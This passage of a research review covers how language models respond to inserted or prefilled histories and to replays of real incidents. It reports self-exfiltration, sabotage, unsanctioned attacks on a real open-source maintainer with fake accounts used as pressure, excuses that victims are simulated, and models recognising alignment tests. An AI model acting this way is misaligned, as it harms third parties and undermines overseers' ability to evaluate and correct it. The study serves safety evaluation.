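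Ortega and colleagues address the problem by treating each action the model has taken as an *intervention*, a change from outside that carries no information about hidden causes. The model then learns about its situation only from what happens after the action. Training a model this way requires a teacher to indicate what an expert would have done at each point in the history, much as the expert does in DAgger. The problem arises only when a hidden factor links actions and observations, so many tasks may not have it.

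A pure text predictor would respond to a deletion inserted into its history as it would to its own, because the text is the same. A model that recognizes the insertion can discount it, because the deletion then reveals nothing about the model's own role. The theory therefore predicts that models continue bad behavior more often when they believe it is their own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that fits this prediction from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Once Claude Opus 4 believed it had begun copying itself out of Anthropic's control, it would generally continue. Anthropic described this as the model deferring too much to a past instance of itself.

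Further training has turned chat models from pure text predictors into assistants. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that these models recognize their own generations and react to them. In one experiment, the researchers told a Llama model there was a 50% chance that they had written the beginning of its response, then asked it to judge whether they had.

### Recognizing inserted text and resisting it

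A supplied prefix is also called a *prefill*. Wang and colleagues define *prefill awareness* as a model's ability to distinguish inserted or edited text from its own. They measure *detection* and *resistance*. A model shows detection if, when asked, it correctly says that some of its earlier text was not its own. It shows resistance if its final answer departs from the position in the inserted text, whether or not it noticed the insertion.

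A model might reject harmful text simply because it is harmful, so the researchers used harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They started with 1,527 questions and asked each in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

They then inserted text that argued for or against the model's usual choice. The text was either reasoning that broke off mid-sentence, roughly the first 25 words of the answer, or a complete earlier answer followed by the user asking for a final choice. The table gives Opus 4.5's results, in percent, for text that argued against its preference.

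| Inserted text | Detected | Detected but followed anyway | Resisted without detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished reasoning | 34 | 11 | 25 |
| Start of the answer | 35 | 28 | 12 |
| Complete earlier answer | 9 | 4 | 28 |

Opus 4.5 never disowned text it had written. Four of the eight models tested detected almost none of the inserted text, though they still resisted some of it. Across all models, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08).

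The detection rates are low partly because the model had to answer immediately. When Opus 4.5 could reason first, its *balanced accuracy* for inserted reasoning rose to 96%. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the model correctly identifies inserted text and how often it correctly identifies its own, so guessing gives 50%. A warning at the start of the conversation that some text might be inserted also raised detection and resistance. A model may therefore act on the difference between inserted text and its own only when something draws attention to it.

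All these tests used finished models. They show that some models can tell inserted text from their own, but they don't show whether a model in training learns different behavior for each.

### Style and preference have different effects

Inserted text can seem foreign because of its wording or its opinion. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by having other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its arguments. For Opus 4.5, foreign wording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, which would raise a 10% chance to 34%. An opposing opinion multiplied the odds by only 1.7.

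An opposing opinion multiplied the odds of resistance by 32 for Opus 4.5 and by at least 6.5 for every other model, while foreign wording had no consistent effect. Models seem to return to their usual preferences regardless of who wrote the text. By contrast, wording strongly affected detection in all three Claude models, but in Gemini 3 Flash only the opinion did.

The researchers also made inserted text harder to recognize by having each model write it, with five of its own ordinary answers as examples to imitate. Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from the 34%, 35% and 9% in the table to 6%, 0% and 0%. Resistance also fell, but by less. This suggests that training prefixes in the model's own style would remove one clue that they are inserted. Self-ReSET's prefixes already have that style because the model wrote them. The clue may not always matter, though, since RECAP worked almost as well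 with prefixes from an unrelated model.

On 331 questions about ethics and power-seeking, Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the inserted reasoning that opposed its usual answer, compared with 49% on the harmless questions. Its balanced accuracy at detecting that reasoning fell from 67% to 53%, close to guessing. When it objected openly, it typically criticized the question or described the inserted answer as its own mistake. This is encouraging for recovery training because the model could correct bad reasoning while still treating it as its own, as it would have to in actual use.

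### The 88% result and its missing control

Wang and colleagues also tested models on long histories of serious misbehavior. They took 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent misbehaved, for example by stealing model weights or sabotaging research, and cut each at a random point in its last quarter. The tested model continued from there and then said whether it had written the earlier messages. In 88% of cases, Opus 4.5 said it had not.

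This figure has no control for false positives. A control would need transcripts in which Opus 4.5 itself misbehaved just as seriously, and these are hard to obtain. Without them, we can't tell whether the model recognized that another author wrote the transcripts or would deny any serious misbehavior, even its own.

In tests with ordinary transcripts, the researchers had models solve real programming problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, then asked them about their own and other models' work. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful solutions. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a solution if it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to remember the whole thinking process behind a solution by Claude Sonnet 4.5. If success affects whether a model claims a transcript, misbehavior may also make the model more likely to disown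 it.

Another problem was that the testing software could add a hidden identification tag to each of GPT-5.2's saved messages when it reloaded them. The tested models received these tags, but the viewer the researchers used to read transcripts didn't show them. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as evidence that it had not written the messages, and removing them changed its attribution rate on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. A training pipeline that adds such a tag would give the model a perfectly reliable way to tell which histories are inserted.

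Accuracy also depended on the question's wording. On the programming transcripts, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was 80% when the question mentioned that someone might have inserted the messages, and 54% when it didn't.

In a more controlled experiment, researchers gave 14 models the same conversations with some of the assistant's turns replaced. The best model, Opus 4.6, could rank a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 rarely remarked on the replacement, and the other models never did. So a model's failure to remark on a replaced turn is weak evidence that it treats the history as its own.

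### What an agent's history includes besides text

For an agent, a convincing history also needs a matching environment, including files, running programs and the clock. If the restored machine's clock shows July but a live website has posts from October, the agent can notice the mismatch. Other people are the hardest part to restore, because a colleague who has answered an email can't be returned to the state they were in before answering it.

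Researchers often avoid these problems by having another language model invent the result of each action, but the invented results must then agree with everything the agent has already seen. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how agents check this. In one simulated hacking exercise, Claude Opus 5 considered whether a website's security certificate would pass a real cryptographic check. A language model can't easily invent a certificate that passes, even though it can easily write that one is valid.

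Models differ widely in how often they state that their tool results were fabricated. In those exercises, GPT-6 Astra did so in 89% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%, and every other model in fewer than 10%.

Models can also mistake real surroundings for artificial ones, so a model that calls its surroundings fake hasn't necessarily found a flaw in the restoration. *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a model that was connected to the real internet but concluded that it was in a replica, partly because one reply came back in 0.155 seconds. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign that it was in a simulation.

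Better simulations are possible, at least for ordinary programming. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) simulated the use of coding assistants inside an AI company. The models tested could not reliably distinguish the simulated transcripts from real ones.

The form of the history also matters. When an agent's transcript becomes too long, the software replaces it with a summary, which is called *compaction*. Anthropic stopped at many points in one long run by Mythos 5 and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model almost never acknowledged that they might just before the second compaction, but did so about 40% of the time just after it, while still working on the same task. A researcher who restores a summary instead of the full transcript may therefore be testing a somewhat different state, much as a stale memory changes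 the state of a game-playing network.

### Editing reasoning or sampling it again

To find out what caused an action, researchers often edit the reasoning that came before it, and editing by hand creates an injected state. *Thought Branches* (Macar and colleagues, 2025) compares such edits with *resampling*, in which the model writes new continuations from the same point and the researcher keeps one with the desired content. It argues that interpreting a model's reasoning requires resampling. Researchers can also use resampling to measure how resilient a sentence is, by repeatedly removing it and checking whether the model writes it again.

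Resampling keeps the text in the model's own style. But if the researcher needs many samples to get the desired sentence, the model will seldom write that sentence in normal use. The same is true of PrefixRL's stored solutions.

An experiment by Anthropic shows why the effect of an edit can be hard to interpret. Anthropic replayed a run in which a model had attacked a real company, and counted how often the model stopped within ten actions. Without an edit, it stopped in 5.5% of replays. It always stopped when a statement that the target was real was inserted into its reasoning, and never stopped when the inserted statement was that the internet was simulated. A neutral statement raised the rate to 14%. That increase may be partly chance, but it could also mean that inserting any text affects the model. A neutral edit is therefore a fairer baseline than an untouched transcript.

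### Replaying real incidents

Anthropic's replays come from hacking exercises in which a model had to find secret text on a practice network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped when it recognized that the company was real.

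In July 2026, UK AISI had a similar incident, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed this run without internet access. The table compares the model's behavior in the original run and in the replays.

| Original behavior | Starting point of the replay | How often it recurred |
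|---|---|---|
| Research model concludes that the internet is simulated | The start of its deliberation | 75% |
| Research model recognizes a real company and stops attacking | The moment of recognition | 5.5% within ten actions |
| Mythos 5 commits to uploading a malicious package | Just before the commitment | About 45% took actions outside the exercise |
| Mythos 5 attacks the software project | Just before it submits the code | 100% continued the attack |

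A low rate of recurrence doesn't prove that a replay is inaccurate, because the original run is a single sample and the research model may have been lucky to stop when it did. If its chance of stopping were 5.5% in every ten actions, regardless of what came before, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If a model that fails to stop early tends to keep going, the chance of stopping within 100 actions is much lower. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

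The UK replays began from an edited compaction summary. The original had described the people involved as "personas", which the researchers changed to neutral wording. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. A language model without internet access supplied the tool results for up to 50 turns, drawing on the original transcript where it could. Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack or prepared to do so in all 25 replays. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25.

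The replays also reproduced the model's excuses from the original run. Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as simulated, citing evidence that fit a real person equally well. One example was a project file written for an AI coding assistant, a tool that many human programmers also use.

But the 100% figure applies only from a point the model had already reached through its own bad decisions, so it doesn't show how often the model would get there from the true start. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of some kind in 9 of the 43 original runs, or 21%. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Those runs don't measure the rate from the true start either, because each began with a summary of earlier failed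 attempts.

Misbehavior already in the history may encourage more, as Anthropic warns about its own replays and as Ortega and colleagues' theory would predict. Anthropic also found that a model's recent activity can outweigh an instruction. When researchers inserted a user message restricting Mythos 5 to the systems named in its task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the message came immediately before the replay began, but only 40% of the time if three turns of the model's own activity came in between. A correction at the end of an inserted history may therefore seem more effective than it would be a few turns into real work.

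Asking the model about an inserted history doesn't reveal how it will act there. In the UK replays, only after about four clarifications did Mythos 5 usually say, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. When the researchers let it continue the task from the same summary, it still attacked. Five of the six other models in the main comparison showed a similar gap between their answers and actions, although for some the gap nearly disappeared when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real.

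Recognizing the simulation probably doesn't explain Mythos 5's attacks, since the model considered whether its tool results were simulated in only 9% of the replays. Test recognition is a greater concern when a model behaves well. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. They recommend taking bad behavior seriously even when a model calls its situation simulated, because models made the same claim while attacking real people.
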